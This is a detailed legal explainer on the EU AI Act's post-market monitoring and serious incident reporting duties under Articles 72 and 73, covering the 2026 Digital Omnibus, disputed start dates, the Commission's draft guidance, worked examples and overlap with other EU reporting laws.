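# Post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act (Articles 72 and 73)

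## What providers must monitor, and when the duties start

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, requires openness about systems such as chatbots, and leaves everything else alone. An estimate made while the European Commission, the EU's executive body, was preparing the law put this last group at 85% of all AI systems, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

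Two of the Act's duties apply once a high-risk system is in use. Article 72 requires the provider to keep track of how the system performs, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death the system led to, to a national authority within two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the case. Readings of the law differ on when these duties begin, mainly because of a 2026 amendment meant to give companies more time.

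### Who is responsible, and for which systems

Both duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and runs it under its own name is both.

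Article 6 of the Act sorts high-risk systems into two classes. The first covers systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as one example. The second class covers systems that are products regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

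The Act's own duties apply to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and (since July 2026) machinery, sector law replaces those duties, so Articles 72 and 73 do not bind the manufacturer directly.

### What Article 72 requires

The Act defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of its product, to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*). The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds a reason for monitoring that is specific to AI, since some systems keep learning after sale. The product that people use in its third year may therefore differ from the one that passed the tests. A recital is a numbered explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret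 the articles but is not binding by itself.

Article 72 requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and the risk. A surgical robot therefore needs much closer monitoring than a tool that helps to mark school exams. The article sets no minimum number of checks and no fixed interval between them.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse relevant data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so it cannot simply wait for complaints. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but Article 72 does not oblige deployers to supply it. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system in line with its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant, but a provider that wants a steady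 flow of outcome data will probably have to write that into the contract. The monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data of police and other law-enforcement deployers, so the maker of a facial recognition tool for the police depends heavily on what the police choose to share.

The data collected must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can fail this check even when customers are satisfied with it, for instance if the staff who are supposed to oversee it have begun to approve all its outputs.

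The provider must also write a post-market monitoring plan that sets out how it will monitor the system. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider must draw up before the system goes on sale.

Many manufacturers already do similar monitoring under other laws. Medical device makers, for example, must run post-market surveillance under the EU's device rules. Article 72(4) lets providers of Section A products add the AI elements to their existing monitoring system and plan, if the result protects people equally well. Banks and insurers have the same choice for the systems in point 5 of Annex III, such as credit scoring, where financial services law already regulates their internal governance. The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online edition of the amended text, includes both options.

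Suppose a firm sells CV-sorting software to 200 employers. Before launch, the software's shortlists agreed with those of experienced recruiters in 91% of cases. The firm's monitoring plan commits it to investigate if the figure falls below 88% in any month, either overall or for any group of applicants it tracks. Article 72 sets no threshold, so the firm chose this one itself. Its contracts require employers to send it a sample of decisions each month. One month the figure drops to 84%, almost entirely because the software fails to recognise a new type of vocational certificate. The firm tells employers to review applications with that certificate by hand, corrects the fault, reruns the original accuracy tests and updates its risk file. Without the monthly sample the fault might have lasted for years, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected and employers never see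 the good candidates they missed. If the rejections amounted to unlawful discrimination, the firm would also have to consider a report under Article 73.

### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, included both duties, as Article 61 (monitoring) and Article 62 (reporting). It gave providers 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, kept the 15-day limit in its December 2022 position. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to shorten it to 72 hours.

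The 2024 text kept 15 days as the ordinary reporting limit and added shorter limits for the most serious cases. It also kept a phrase from Parliament's version that means the reporting period can start when the deployer, not just the provider, becomes aware of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The monitoring article changed less, and its core, a proportionate system with active data collection and a written plan, stayed almost the same through three years of negotiation.

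The 2024 text also required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template for the monitoring plan that listed the elements every plan had to contain. When that date passed, the EU institutions were already negotiating an amendment that would remove the template. That amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026.

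Instead of the binding template, the Commission must now publish guidance "including a template" by 2 September 2027, under the amended Article 72(3). Recital 41 makes clear that using this template is voluntary. The Commission argued that dropping the prescribed format gives businesses more flexibility, and the legislators also wanted providers to be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The argument has some merit, since a hospital supplier and a recruitment start-up have little in common. However, national authorities will receive plans in many different formats, which makes it harder to compare providers or to notice that a plan leaves something out. Article 72(4) also still has providers of regulated products integrate their AI monitoring "using the template", as if it were compulsory, although recital 41 suggests that it is not.

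The larger change postponed the high-risk rules. The technical standards that tell companies in detail how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, and many of the national authorities meant to enforce those requirements were not in place on time. The Commission first proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. Parliament and the Council made those outer limits the fixed start dates instead. Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

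### Whether the duties have already begun

The Omnibus postponed duties in Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which it did not postpone. If their placement in Chapter IX determines when they apply, the monitoring and reporting duties started in August 2026. Otherwise, they are still a year or more away.

| | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements in the 2024 text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
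| High-risk requirements after the Omnibus | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73, if only Chapter III moved | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73, if they follow Chapter III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The plain wording of Article 113 supports the early date. The article sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions, none of which mentions Chapter IX. The Omnibus did not change the general date, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, accordingly lists both duties as applicable since 2 August 2026.

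They even describe the duties for Annex I products as "brought forward", with good textual reason. The 2024 version of Article 113, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" to August 2027. That phrase is broad enough to include monitoring and incident reporting. The Omnibus replaced it with a closed list of three sections. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 already limited the delay to those sections, and the limit was still there after seven months of negotiation, so it is hard to dismiss as a drafting error.

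Still, a law meant to give companies more time would have given the maker of a surgical robot a full year less, with nine days' notice from publication.

*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank and financial supervisor, explicitly supports the later dates. It states that providers of Annex III systems must report serious incidents from 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, but gives no reasoning. The usual argument is that Articles 72 and 73 apply only to "high-risk AI systems", that Article 6 alone decides which systems those are, and that Article 6 is in the postponed part of the Act. On this reading, no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so the two duties do not yet cover any systems. Article 72 also requires providers to check their systems against the Section 2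 requirements, which do not yet apply either. This is weaker support for delaying Article 73, because a provider can report a death without referring to Section 2.

The argument from Article 6 goes too far if taken strictly, because the high-risk category evidently has some legal use already. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale, and its chapter, on innovation, has applied since August 2026. If no system could be high-risk before December 2027, Article 60 would have nothing to regulate until then. The legislators also write in recital 9 of the Omnibus of "providers of high-risk AI systems" who correct bias to prepare for requirements that have not yet started.

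Article 111(2) supports the later dates more strongly. As amended, it provides that "this Regulation", which includes Chapter IX, applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the start date of Chapter III only if those systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. For example, the provider of CV-sorting software that went on sale in October 2026, before the start date of 2 December 2027, falls outside Articles 72 and 73 unless the software's design changes significantly on or after that date. The same holds for every Annex III system launched before then. Even if the two articles have formally applied since August 2026, they therefore cover hardly any systems on the market.

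Defenders of the early date have two replies. The first is that "date of application of Chapter III" is ambiguous, because the chapter has more than one such date. Its Section 4, on the bodies that certify products, has applied since August 2025. But according to recital 39, the exemption covers systems already on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and for a provider of high-risk systems those are surely the postponed ones. The second reply is stronger. Read literally, Article 111(2) would also exempt existing high-risk systems from the Act's transparency rules, which the Commission treats as applicable since August 2026, so perhaps "this Regulation" has a narrower meaning than it appears to. Recital 39 again supports the literal reading, since it allows providers to keep selling older systems "without any additional obligations".

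The EU legislators' reasons for the delay also favour the later dates, though less decisively. Recital 40 mentions postponing only Sections 1 to 3, which supports the early reading. But the problems it cites, missing standards and missing authorities, affect monitoring and reporting just as much. It also states the aim of preserving the gap between the start dates for Annex III and Annex I, which the early reading would eliminate for Articles 72 and 73. Recital 42 is stronger evidence. It requires new rules for machinery that mirror the high-risk requirements, including Articles 72 and 73, and sets their start at 2 August 2028 to match "the relevant high-risk AI system rules". The drafters seem to have seen monitoring and reporting as part of the package that was delayed. The September 2027 deadline for the Commission's guidance also fits the later dates, since it falls three months before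 the Annex III date but thirteen months after August 2026.

The Commission has not said explicitly when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply after the Omnibus, though its timeline and FAQ suggest 2027 and 2028. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of Article 73, but it was published in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, updated after the amendment, lists what authorities can enforce from August 2026: the rules on general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy. The list does not include monitoring or incident reporting, and the timeline puts the "rules for high-risk AI systems" under 2027 and 2028. The Commission's FAQ gives the same years for the "obligations"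 for high-risk systems. Neither document mentions Articles 72 and 73 by number. Law firms have mostly used the same broad wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), for instance, treats the high-risk obligations as one block that starts in 2027 and 2028 and does not discuss Chapter IX separately.

The later dates are the better reading, mainly because of Article 111(2), though only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. Real-world testing is a likely exception. Article 60(7) requires a provider that discovers a serious incident during such a test to report it under Article 73. The exemption in Article 111(2) covers systems already on the market, and a system still being tested is not yet on the market. Incident reporting has therefore probably been compulsory for these tests since August 2026.

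### Systems already on the market

The exemption for older systems has no general end date, so it will affect monitoring long after 2027. According to recital 39, it depends on when the first unit of a given "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market, so it also covers units sold later. If a provider sells one unit of its CV-sorting software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same software in 2029 or 2032 with no duty to monitor it under Article 72 or to report incidents under Article 73. This gives providers an incentive to launch early and then avoid changing the design.

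How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a "significant change". The preamble to the 2024 Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. That definition fits older systems badly, since most of them never had a conformity assessment under the Act. Rebuilding a recruitment tool on a different model surely counts as significant, and correcting a typo in a menu surely doesn't. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on a year of new data counts, which many providers do routinely. A provider that updates its software every few weeks may lose the exemption quite soon, while one that sells a fixed product inside a machine could keep it for the life of the design.

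Under the last sentence of Article 111(2), providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply "in any case" by 2 August 2030. This reads more naturally as a limit on the exemption for older systems than as an extended deadline for all such systems, which is how the law firm Cooley presents it. On that reading, an older system in a benefits office must meet the rules by August 2030 even if nobody has changed its design, while a new one that enters service in 2028 must meet them from the start, like any other. The 2030 date was already in the 2024 text. The Commission's FAQ gives 31 December 2030 for these systems and still ties the exemption to August 2026, but the article prevails over the FAQ on both dates.

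The first incident reports under Article 73 will therefore come from a small share of the AI in use. In early 2028, that share will consist of Annex III systems launched or redesigned within the previous few months. If an employer were running 2026 recruitment software alongside a competing product from 2028, the Act would require only the newer product's provider to monitor for a fall in accuracy.

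## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents, but not every fault. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of four kinds of harm, marked (a) to (d) below. Article 73 sets the deadlines, which run from the day of awareness. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate deadlines.

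| What happened | Latest report |
|---|---|
| (a) Death of a person | 10 days |
| (a) Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
| (c) Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

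A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms interests people share across borders. Article 3(61) covers a breach that affects people in at least two member states besides the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based. It also covers the same kind of breach committed by one operator in at least three member states at once. The article doesn't join the two descriptions with "and" or "or", so it is not certain that meeting one is enough.

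The deadlines are outer limits. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. If engineers confirm on the third day that a software fault started a fire, the provider cannot wait until the fifteenth. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. In the two-day cases, Article 73 does not mention a causal link, so the provider must report even if it does not yet know what went wrong.

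Two days is rarely enough to investigate an incident, so Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it acts.

### The Commission's draft guidance

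Article 73(7) required the European Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. No final version had appeared by early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The draft looks unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, and a sentence on when to involve product certifiers stops at the colon. Even a final version would not bind the courts, but national authorities would probably follow it.

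The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a "but for" test for causation. The system caused the harm if, without the incident or malfunction, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. This includes harm caused indirectly, through a human decision. For example, an AI system indirectly causes harm if it misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient suffers as a result. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, calls the mix of "likely" and "indirect" causes confusing without numerical criteria. However, such criteria seem unlikely to help a hospital decide whether a missed tumour counts.

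A bigger problem is the exception for "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors by users. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised in the United States, 43 of which had been recalled. The most common type of problem recorded for the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, concerned how people used the device. A provider that blamed the user in every such case would fail to report much of what goes wrong in practice. The Commission's draft does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which surely includes a doctor trusting a confident output too much, but it does not give that example.

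The thresholds for the other harms vary a good deal. For health the bar is fairly low, since a hospital stay or a temporary impairment of a body function can be enough. For infrastructure it is very high, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft guidance gives examples such as:

- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure
- contamination of water, soil or air
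- permanent loss of essential records
- the loss of a rail junction or substation that would take years to replace

A three-day blackout would not have to be reported if everyone was reconnected and no equipment was destroyed, but any deaths it caused would. If nobody knows after two days whether the damage is permanent, the provider should still send an initial report.

Under the draft, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost of the damage should also "in any case" exceed 5% of the purchase price, though exceeding 5% is not enough on its own. For a building that cost €20 million, the minimum is €1 million, so €900,000 of damage would not count.

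The Commission also reads Article 73(3) as covering a widespread infringement only if it is a serious incident too. That seems right, since Article 73(3) shortens the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 is about serious incidents.

### Investigating without hiding the cause

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73(6) forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. If the maker of an exam-marking tool retrains it and deletes the old version, nobody can run the same exam papers through that version to see why it failed certain pupils. The draft guidance extends the rule to changes in general, and the factors it lists for consideration include software updates to the components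 involved, overwritten training data and modified log files.

AFME objects that responding to an incident generally means making such changes, and wants the ban to cover only those that "may significantly affect" an investigation. Article 73(6) only requires the provider to inform the authority before making the change, so a bank that understandably wants to fix a faulty credit model today can do so without waiting for permission. It would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. AFME's wording would also let the company under investigation judge which evidence is significant.

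### How large a rights violation must be

The main dispute about scope concerns point (c) of Article 3(49), which covers infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The other three points include the word "serious", but this one does not. Read literally, point (c) makes the unlawful rejection of one job applicant a serious incident.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). The Commission reasons that point (c) must have a threshold too because the whole reporting duty concerns serious incidents, and that without one, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people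 from certain neighbourhoods.

Industry groups want a narrower duty. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked the Commission to keep the definition of a serious incident proportionate. AFME asked for objective criteria for "large scale", comparable to the 5% figure for property. It also wants to exempt rights violations that a company must already report under data protection law.

One argument for a broader duty is that the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which lists almost the same harms, requires a "serious" breach of rights, while the EU legislators left that word out. Another is that Article 73 sets a special two-day deadline for infringements that spread across several countries, which suggests that the ordinary 15-day deadline was meant for smaller ones.

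Some would also include near misses, where a system fails but nobody comes to harm. US medical-device rules already cover some near misses, since a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nuclear power, civil aviation, health care and pharmaceuticals, and concludes that reporting could help to manage AI risks by enabling learning and promoting accountability. A near miss can be as useful for learning as an accident. But the Commission could not add near misses through guidance. That would require an amendment, because Article 3(49) covers only events that lead to harm. Smaller rights violations need no amendment, since the literal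 text already includes them.

The "large scale" test is the weakest part of the Commission's position, because an incident can be grave even if it affects only one person. If a facial recognition error, in breach of EU law, puts an innocent man in a police cell for a weekend, that is a grave interference with his liberty, but under the draft nobody has to report it. Some filter makes sense, since few people would call every minor breach of data protection law a serious incident, but a test of significance alone would exclude trivial cases and still cover his.

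The draft is also inconsistent on this point. Its examples of indirect harm include a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags one person as unreliable, which leads a lender to refuse them a loan. AFME noticed that one refused loan is not large scale. The draft introduces the list as examples of how a system may cause "the serious harms specified in Article 3(49)", so the Commission could not easily answer that the example illustrates causation and not seriousness. A wrong score also need not breach a rights obligation. A bank's compliance officer who reads both passages cannot tell whether to report the case. The simplest fix would be to change the example to a group of borrowers. A provider that learns of one such refusal should at least check whether the same error has affected others, because large-scale discrimination is usually first discovered through a single case.

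### A worked example: whose awareness counts

A CV-screening tool first goes on sale in January 2028, after the Act's rules for Annex III systems have started to apply. A recruitment company uses it in four member states. On 1 March 2028 the company finds that the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity in all four, and on 2 March it tells the provider.

This is a serious incident on any reading of point (c). It is very probably also a widespread infringement, because the same operator is committing the same unlawful practice in four member states at once. The draft guidance defines "collective interests" as interests that a group of people shares, and equal treatment of minority applicants easily fits that definition. The provider might still argue that job applications are a smaller matter than the Commission's examples, which are environmental protection, public health and the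 functioning of democratic institutions. The two-day deadline should therefore apply, or the 15-day deadline if the provider's argument succeeds.

| Deadline | If the deployer's awareness counts (1 March) | If only the provider's awareness counts (2 March) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Friday 3 March | Saturday 4 March |
| 15 days | Thursday 16 March | Friday 17 March |

Under Regulation 1182/71, which sets the EU's general rules on time limits, a deadline that falls on a Saturday moves to the next working day, so the 4 March deadline would probably become Monday 6 March.

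The difference comes from the phrase "or, where applicable, the deployer", which Article 73 kept from Parliament's version. If those words mean that the deployer's knowledge always starts the reporting period, the provider here has one day left when it first hears of the problem. If the recruitment company had waited until 4 March to call, the deadline would have passed before the provider knew of the problem.

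The phrase more likely refers to cases where the deployer has to file the report because it cannot reach the provider. Article 73(5) uses the same words, and there they can only mean a deployer that is submitting a report. Article 73(4), however, requires an immediate report of a death once the provider "or the deployer" suspects a link, without the qualifier. The draft does not settle the question, because one paragraph counts from the awareness of the "provider/deployer" and another mentions only the provider. Until the Commission or a court decides, a careful provider will count from 1 March and require its customers by contract to call the same day.

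Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident "immediately", then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission reads this as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. AFME asks why deployers get 24 hours when providers get 15 days. The deployer only has to pass on what it has seen, while the provider has to work out whether its system caused the incident. A longer period for deployers would also make little sense alongside a two-day deadline. AFME has a stronger case for requesting more detail on when a deployer must take over, because a deployer such as a recruitment company does not have the technical records needed to explain the fault.

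### What the report form asks for

The Commission published a draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), with the guidance. The first section covers administrative facts: which authority receives the report, when the incident happened and was detected, what kind of harm it caused, and whether the company has reported it under another law. The second identifies the system, including its software version and its number in the EU database. The third covers the incident itself, its effects and likely cause, the estimated number of users affected, and any remedial action.

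The fourth section covers the provider's preliminary findings and, in the final report, the root cause. The provider must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. The last section is for general comments. A provider can mark its final report "non-reportable" and explain why, which makes it easier to send an early report when in doubt. The form states that submitting it is not an admission that the system failed.

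The form would serve the CV-screening case poorly. It has no box for a widespread infringement, although that is what triggers the two-day deadline. It has a field for the number of users affected, but the user here is the recruitment company, and the people harmed are the rejected applicants. It has no field for which groups were harmed. One date field is labelled "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", which could lead the provider to start counting only once it has decided that the incident is reportable, although the Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

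Although AFME wants to report less, it asked for more fields, including whether the decision was automated and a reference number for any data protection report. It also wants a secure way to attach logs and model versions, which would help investigators more than another field would.

### What incident reports catch and miss

The best available evidence on how such reports work in practice comes from US medical devices. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to the event reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, of which 594 concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Most of the devices had few reports or none. The paper's breakdown does not support its claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, because the four most-reported product types add up to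 only 82%. The two products with the most reports are not necessarily worse than the rest, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

About 91% of the reports concern malfunctions. Only two concern deaths, and neither links the death to the device. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the reports, and the location is missing from all of them.

These reports mostly catch failures that somebody notices immediately, such as a wrong microbe or an implausible glucose reading. According to Babic and colleagues, the FDA's categories are poorly suited to problems typical of AI, such as a loss of accuracy when the patient population changes, or worse results for one ethnic group. Such problems seldom look like events, because each output seems ordinary and the pattern appears only when many patients are compared.

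Discrimination by a CV-screening tool is hard to see for the same reason. Either the provider, through its Article 72 monitoring, or the deployer, on its own initiative, has to compare outcomes across groups. By limiting reports of fundamental rights infringements to large-scale cases, the Commission would make Article 73 depend heavily on how well that monitoring works.

Ren and colleagues also measured how often reports preceded or accompanied a recall. They searched the FDA's database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source, so a regulator relying on these two sources alone would have had no warning of those recalls. The search relied on matching names, so it may have missed some entries. The reports that did exist were informative, since half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources were recalled, compared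 with 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither.

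## Overlap with other reporting laws, and enforcement

One failure of an AI system can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws. Article 73 limits the overlap in two cases. Paragraph 9, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits AI Act reporting to infringements of fundamental rights when the provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. Paragraph 10 applies the same limit to medical devices, including laboratory tests, and lets each member state choose which authority receives those reports.

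The manufacturer may still have to file two reports. Suppose software that reads chest scans misses tumours far more often in women than in men. The manufacturer reports the patient harm under medical device law. If the pattern breaches EU equality law, the manufacturer also reports the discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to a different authority.

Five other regimes matter most. The device deadlines below come from the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, which covers the EU rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. Most of the other deadlines come from *Digital omnibus* (2026), a position paper by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association.

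| Law | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device regulations | Manufacturer | National device authority | 2 days for a public health threat, 10 days for death or serious deterioration of health, 15 days for other serious incidents |
| DORA (digital resilience in finance) | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | Financial supervisor | 4 hours, with an update at 72 hours and a final report after a month |
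| NIS2 (cybersecurity) | "Essential" and "important" entities, such as energy companies | National incident response team or competent authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, a final report a month later |
| CER (resilience of critical infrastructure) | Critical entities, such as grid operators | National competent authority | 24 hours, with a final report a month later |
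| GDPR (personal data breaches) | The organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system could have to file three of these reports in about two weeks. For example, a faulty update might take its lending service offline and expose applicants' files, and while fixing the problem, the bank might discover that the system has been rejecting people from certain neighbourhoods. The bank would have to report the outage under DORA within hours, the data breach under the GDPR within three days and the discrimination under the AI Act within fifteen days. The DORA and AI Act reports would normally go to the same financial supervisor, because the AI Act makes that supervisor the market surveillance authority for banks.

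A GDPR report cannot replace the AI Act report, because Article 73(9) still requires providers to report infringements of fundamental rights. The exemption AFME wants for violations already reported under data protection law would therefore need an amendment to the Act, not just guidance. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* leaves the overlap with the GDPR for later.

### Toys, lifts and machinery

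Other regulated products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts, have no exemption. The draft acknowledges that their makers may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product law, and again says an explanation will follow. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, AI Act duties that it can limit because product law already gives the same protection. But that power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the duplicate reporting duty.

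Machinery moved to Section B in July 2026 and must have its own counterparts to Articles 72 and 73 by 2 August 2028. The Commission has to add them to the Machinery Regulation as "health and safety requirements", which leaves some doubt about whether they will cover discrimination. For example, a factory robot might use a camera to stop its arm when a worker comes close, but recognise workers with darker skin less reliably. The new rules would surely cover an injury. It is less clear that they would cover the discrimination itself, although the Omnibus also requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act.

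### Suppliers to critical infrastructure

The exemption in Article 73(9) depends on the provider's duties, not on the sector, and the Commission's draft guidance gets this wrong for critical infrastructure. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Because NIS2 and CER apply to these sectors, the Commission concludes that only rights violations need reporting for AI systems used in them. But NIS2 places its reporting duties on listed types of entity, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* shows, and CER places them on critical entities. These are mainly infrastructure operators, which under the AI Act are often deployers rather than providers.

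Suppose a software company sells a grid operator an AI system that protects a substation from overload. The system misjudges the load, the substation burns out, and replacing it will take two years. The operator reports the incident under NIS2 and CER within 24 hours. The software company doesn't run a grid and has no equivalent reporting duty, so it should report under Article 73 within two days. Under the draft, it would not have to report at all, even if the same software protects thirty other substations.

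The draft's approach has some merit. Public authorities hear about the blackout from the operator sooner than Article 73 requires, and engineers avoid filing duplicate reports during the outage. The market surveillance authority should also hear of it, because Article 26(5) requires the operator, as deployer, to notify that authority. But the operator probably cannot explain the fault and may not know who else uses the software. The provider's duty under Article 73(6) to investigate, and to avoid altering the evidence, also follows from a report under Article 73(1), so it may never start if the provider has nothing to report.

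Elsewhere the draft contradicts this. It says that if an operator has reported a severe disruption under NIS2 and an AI provider learns that its system caused it, the provider should treat the disruption as a serious incident, provided it is irreversible. This instruction would serve little purpose if the provider had nothing to report. For banks and public bodies, the draft uses the correct test, limiting their AI Act reports only "insofar as these bodies are obliged to report" under the other law.

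The sector-wide exemption also excludes incidents that no other law covers. If a cyclist dies because an AI system set traffic lights badly, but no network fails and traffic keeps moving, there may be nothing to report under NIS2 or CER. Yet road traffic is in point 2, so under the draft the death would not be reported under the AI Act either. The Commission could fix all this with one sentence limiting the exemption to providers that must themselves report the same incident under another law.

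### One report or several

DIGITALEUROPE makes the fullest case for a single channel. It argues that companies waste time on successive updates when they should be containing the incident, and that authorities receive premature reports they cannot act on. It wants one entry point that covers the AI Act, because it says AI incidents have a clear security or safety dimension. It also wants one core template, with optional fields for each law, so that one report can satisfy them all. Where both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's security law for products with digital elements) apply, it says compliance with either, including its reporting duties, should be enough.

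The Commission's case for a separate AI report rests on its use to market surveillance authorities. According to the draft guidance, the reports should help them spot harmful patterns early, hold providers accountable and order corrections in time. Recital 37 of the Omnibus adds that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The US medical device evidence in the previous section supports separate reporting, since general-purpose report categories captured AI problems poorly.

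The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a company could file through one portal and still answer AI-specific questions, as long as the answers reach the market surveillance authority. DIGITALEUROPE also excludes the Article 73 deadlines from its call for a common 72-hour limit. However, its proposed common threshold is a problem because it starts from the NIS2 idea of a "significant incident", meaning severe operational disruption or substantial damage. That could miss a recruitment tool that discriminates, since such a tool usually runs without disruption. A single report from the operator also cannot replace one from the provider, who knows how the system works and where else it is used.

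### The single entry point and the device reform

The Commission proposed a single entry point in November 2025, in a separate bill on data, privacy and cybersecurity that is also called the Digital Omnibus. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have run it. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the affected regimes as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER, the Cyber Resilience Act and eIDAS (the EU law on electronic identification), but not the AI Act.

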